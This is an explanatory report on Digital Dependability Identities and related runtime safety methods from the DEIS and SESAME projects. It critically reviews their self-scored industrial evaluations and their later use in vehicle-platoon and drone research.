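A Boolean condition must treat the follower's speed measurement as either healthy or not, even when it is only probably healthy. Reich and colleagues planned to add probabilistic reasoning to runtime DDIs, and some of the DEIS partners, including Reich, had already explored it in 2019. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, by Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain observations into probabilities, to estimate which of six states a follower is in. Each state has a prepared response, such as slowing down. If the follower cannot verify its distance or the speed limit, it switches to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which relies only on its own equipment.

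In Kabir and colleagues' design, the follower can partly check its partner because both vehicles measure the gap between them. In the test cases, the follower accepts the measurement only if the two results differ by no more than half a metre. But Kabir and colleagues assume that the communication channels are secure, and although their design uses probabilities, they still assume that engineers can foresee every possible state.

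They also make it necessary to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In one example, the network gives a probability of 53% that distance and speed are both fine, 26% that the follower cannot verify them, and 7% that it is too close. The system acts on the most likely state, so it drives on. Kabir and colleagues call this rule simplistic, and a 7% chance of being too close would be hard to reconcile with an ASIL D safety goal. A usable rule would also have to account for how bad each state is.

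The danger also depends on the surroundings. Schneider and colleagues noted in 2015 that a baler that starts moving unexpectedly is a greater risk near houses than in a remote field, and suggested that map data could help the system choose between guarantees. Reich and Trapp's *SINADRA* (2020) proposes a more general method, situation-aware dynamic risk assessment, in which a vehicle assesses the risk of its current situation. The method uses Bayesian networks too, and considers factors such as road layout, weather and the likely behaviour of others.

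Dynamic risk assessment estimates how much protection a situation requires, and ConSerts establish how much the cooperating systems can provide. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) combines the two methods for mobile robots that share a space with workers. In this project with Hitachi, the engineers linked the runtime risk models to the safety analyses from the design phase, as DDIs do. Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% reduction in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions.

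For vehicles, Schneider and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the two assessments could adjust the values in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety during a journey. The convoy's distance formula comes from the same rules. They describe this as a vision and say that integration is only beginning. ConSerts can meet strict safety standards fairly easily because engineers can develop them with familiar methods. Risk prediction may rely on AI models, and it is still unclear whether engineers can make those equally trustworthy, so Schneider and colleagues would keep a simple conventional safeguard underneath.

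## Did DDIs work, and who took them up?

Four companies in the DEIS project each scored one of their own systems with and without DDIs, and all four gave higher scores on average with them. *Evaluation of a Dependability Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* (Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues, 2019) reports the results, and *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* (Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues, 2020) repeats them and adds a set of scores for runtime DDIs. Reich co-authored both papers. Since then, most use of DDIs has been in research projects that include former DEIS partners.

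### How the companies scored their systems

General Motors scored its driver monitor, Portable Medical Technology scored its app for cancer specialists, and Siemens scored the emergency brake command in the on-board part of a train control system. AVL scored a platoon of heavy trucks, although the project originally announced a driving simulator.

The measures came from three international standards. ISO 25022 covers "quality in use", or quality from the end user's point of view, ISO 25023 covers the system and its software, and ISO 25024 covers data. A focus group of project partners discussed the standards' 185 measures in five online meetings of up to two hours each and kept 58. They wanted measures that were relevant to DDIs and practical to collect, because the companies thought using every measure would be burdensome. For example, they dropped the appearance of the user interface, which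 a DDI doesn't affect. They kept a measure of the share of required accuracy checks on data items that engineers had done.

This is a sensible way to look for where DDIs help. But it removes many of the measures on which DDIs would make no difference, so the averages describe the selected measures, not the overall quality of a system. The members of the focus group also wrote the papers.

Each company chose its own team. The Siemens team had four members, all specialists in safety or reliability. The teams used the formulas in the standards but settled on the values through expert judgement and consensus. Each score lies between 0 and 1. Regan and colleagues report the gains as percentages, but these are really points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.63 is a gain of 13. The average gains were:

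| Type of quality | Design time, four systems | Runtime, two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in use | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| System and software | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| Data | 17.5 | 26.8 |

Only General Motors and AVL scored runtime DDIs, because the other two cases did not involve them.

### What lies behind the averages

The largest average design-time gain is 39 points, for efficiency, and it depends heavily on Siemens, which raised its own score from 0.05 to 0.95, a gain of 90 points. The other three reported gains of 18, 19 and 29, so the average without Siemens is 22. Siemens explained that "we are expecting a significant increase" in the objectives it could achieve in the same time, and a significant decrease in cost. This is a forecast, but it is listed in the same column as scores that readers will take for results. Leaving out only this score lowers the average gain for quality in use from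 25.2 to about 21.

The companies' results also differ widely. These are the average design-time gains for each company, worked out from the printed scores:

| Type of quality | General Motors | AVL | Siemens | Portable Medical Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in use | 11.8 | 19.3 | 39.3 | 30.5 |
| System and software | 4.4 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 22.3 |
| Data | 8.4 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 33.8 |

Portable Medical Technology reported large gains on every measure, and General Motors reported small ones. The difference may partly reflect where each company started. Portable Medical Technology's score for the completeness of its data rose from 0.25 to 0.88 with a DDI, whereas Siemens gave itself a full score both with and without one because its train control system has to meet safety standards either way. DDIs may therefore add less where certification already forces a company to keep its data in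 order. However, four systems are too few to establish this, and some teams may have scored themselves more generously than others.

Under system and software quality, both papers show the reliability of Siemens's system falling from 0.75 to 0.63. That fall would make the average reliability gain across the four companies 2.5 points, but the papers report 7.0. A starting score of 0.57 would give exactly 7.0, so 0.75 may be a misprint, though neither paper mentions a problem. If the fall is real, the overall gain for system and software quality is 10.3 instead of 10.9. The other twenty design-time averages follow from the printed scores.

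AVL's scores raise a more serious problem. The design-time and runtime tables both give starting scores for the platoon without a DDI, and one would expect these to match. General Motors' starting scores are nearly identical in the two tables, but all 21 of AVL's differ. Its starting score for efficiency is 0.25 in one table and 0.75 in the other, and for portability it is 0 in one and 0.90 in the other. AVL may have assessed the engineering process the first time and the working platoon the second, but Regan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because AVL supplies half of the runtime evidence and most of the gain. Its average runtime gain for data quality is 38.5 points, compared with 15.2 for General Motors.

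Even if the scores are correct, DDIs may not have caused the gains. AVL and Siemens both raised their security scores from 0 to 0.2, and both attributed the increase to new authentication rules, which a company can introduce without a DDI. No team put the same effort into another method for comparison, and no outside assessor checked the scores. The teams also knew which scores were supposed to be higher.

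The study's heading "freedom from risk" covers economic risk, so a 20-point gain under it is not evidence about injuries. The study also didn't count how many dangers engineers found or missed. CORDIS describes the project as promising significantly lower development time and cost of ownership, but neither paper reports hours worked or money spent.

Regan and colleagues acknowledge that some measures did not apply to every system and that some did not improve everywhere. Portability, for example, improved in only one of the four systems at design time. The measures that did not apply also affect the averages. Siemens called data confidentiality not applicable and scored it zero with and without DDIs, yet the zero gain still counts towards the average as if DDIs had failed to help. The caveats do not cover the self-scoring or the missing comparison group, and the papers' conclusion that the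 results "demonstrate the positive impact" of DDIs is too strong.

The scores are better evidence of where experienced engineers thought DDIs would be useful. Traceability, the ability to follow data back to their source, had the highest design-time gain of any data measure, at 26.8 points. Even Siemens, which reported no change in seven of the ten kinds of data quality, raised its traceability score from 0.70 to 0.95. This fits the purpose of DDIs, which is to connect claims with their evidence. The lowest gain was 4.5 points for performance, which includes processor load, and there is little reason to expect a package of safety documents to reduce that. The teams were also willing to report no benefit, which makes it less likely that they were merely flattering the project. General Motors gave no extra points for use in new situations because it had not evaluated any, and AVL noted that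 its system took slightly longer to send notifications at runtime.

### A plan for the market

After the funding ended, some of the partners considered how to turn DDIs into a business. In *DDI*, Armengaud, Schneider and colleagues (2021) proposed an agile approach to managing innovation, based on new business models and "co-entrepreneurship". They argued that dependable autonomous systems require new technology, changes in how companies create value together, and answers to questions such as who is liable. Reich was one of the eleven authors, along with people from Siemens, AVL and the University of Hull. Eric Armengaud, who was at AVL when he co-wrote the 2015 proposal, now gave Armengaud Innovate GmbH as his affiliation. The paper describes how DDIs might reach customers, but it is not evidence that any customer wanted them.

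### DDIs for teams of robots

SESAME is the largest later project to use DDIs. It ran from 2021 to 2023, with 18 partners in nine countries and about €7 million in funding, according to PAL Robotics' *SESAME*. At least three of the partners, Fraunhofer, Hull and York, had also been partners in DEIS. SESAME's researchers developed Executable Digital Dependability Identities (EDDIs), which extend DDIs with software for monitoring, diagnosis and response so that robots can react to problems during a mission.

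In *Multi-Partner Project* (2025), Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues tested the idea on three drones that search for people after a disaster. Reich and other researchers from Fraunhofer IESE, Hull and York are co-authors. Each drone has a ConSert that combines estimates of its reliability with the accuracy of its navigation. Depending on the result, the drone continues, holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing. A ConSert for the whole mission then determines whether the remaining drones can take over that drone's work.

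In one test, a drone's battery overheated after 250 seconds and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the SESAME software, the drone returned to base at once for a new battery, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With it, the drone carried on and finished the mission at about 510 seconds. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the software raised the drone's availability from 80% to about 91%, and present this as an improvement in safety.

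The drone test is better evidence of availability than of safety. The software let the drone fly until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, which happened at about the time the mission ended. The drone stayed in the air because the software allowed more risk than the simple rule did, and a 90% threshold would be hard to justify for flights over people. A fairer test would compare the two approaches at the same level of risk, across many kinds of fault.

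In another test, an attacker sent false messages to a drone to push it off course. A security EDDI checked for signs of this using an attack tree, a diagram of the steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. When the network monitoring system raises an alert, the EDDI finds the matching step in the tree and traces the path towards the goal. Nikolaou and colleagues report that it detected the attack immediately. The ConSerts then brought in another drone, which used its camera to help the affected one land without GPS.

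These tests show that researchers can run ConSerts and EDDIs together on real drone hardware. They do not address the original problem, in which systems from different makers meet for the first time, because the three drones were the same model and belonged to one fleet under one control platform.

Organisations that were not DEIS partners also worked with EDDIs in SESAME. The paper *SESAME* (Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce security EDDIs from public databases of known software weaknesses. Engineers describe the robots and their connections, then use the databases and automatic scanners to find weaknesses, and build attack trees from the results. The nine authors all come from organisations outside DEIS: research institutes and universities in Greece and Cyprus, the Cypriot civil defence service and PAL Robotics, a Spanish robot maker. They applied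 the method to drones that monitor critical infrastructure and to robots in a hospital, and report that the tests succeeded.

New people did use EDDIs, including PAL Robotics, a company that sells robots. But they did so in a funded project whose partners had agreed to develop and try EDDIs, so their use cannot show whether PAL Robotics or anyone else would choose them without that support. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, the project's final summary, states that industrial evaluations demonstrated "significant improvements for robotics engineers", but gives no figures. The partners planned to release all their results as open source, for companies to use commercially and for researchers to develop further.

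SESAME also produced extended versions of ODE for safety and for security. CORDIS lists additions that let two analysis tools, HiP-HOPS and safeTbox, produce EDDIs. This makes DDIs easier to use for engineers who already work with those tools. However, the tools come from Hull and Fraunhofer IESE, both DEIS partners, and support from an unconnected software company would be stronger evidence of demand.

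### Use and criticism from outside

The most detailed outside criticism comes from Grechi and colleagues, whose 2025 paper proposed the new way to include attacks in ODE's fault trees. Besides the problem with those trees, they object that ODE has no dedicated element for threats. It can represent a security requirement but not which property the requirement protects, such as confidentiality. Engineers can describe a security risk and its potential harm only through a chain of hazards, failures and attacks, so a security team cannot easily do its analysis on its own.

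None of the five authors worked for a DEIS partner, although some had links to the project's researchers. Two had worked with Yiannis Papadopoulos of Hull, one of the inventors of DDIs, on *Variability management in safety-critical systems design and dependability analysis* (de Oliveira, Braga and colleagues, 2019). Two had also written *Modeling the Variability of System Safety Analysis using State-Machine Diagrams* with Hull researchers (Bressan, de Oliveira and colleagues). Still, Grechi and colleagues found ODE useful enough to extend.

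Other papers contain smaller signs of interest or doubt. *Development Framework for Longitudinal Automated Driving Functions with Off-board Information Integration* (2019) includes DDIs in a framework for automated driving functions that use information from outside the car. It appeared while DEIS was still running, so it doesn't show that interest lasted. According to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on assurance cases for safety-critical systems, SACM, the standard at the root of every DDI, provides the concepts for complete model-based assurance cases, but there were still no approaches or tools to achieve them. The remark is about SACM in general, but DEIS had released its own SACM-based format and scripts years earlier, and these evidently had not convinced everyone in the field that the problem was solved.

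A search in December 2026 found no company that exchanges DDIs with its suppliers in ordinary production, and no standards body or regulator that has adopted DDIs or ODE. It also found no independent review of the DEIS evaluation and no work on DDIs from 2026. Companies rarely publish details of their safety engineering, so some may use DDIs without outsiders knowing. Standards and regulations are usually easier to find, so the lack of any mention in them is stronger evidence against adoption.
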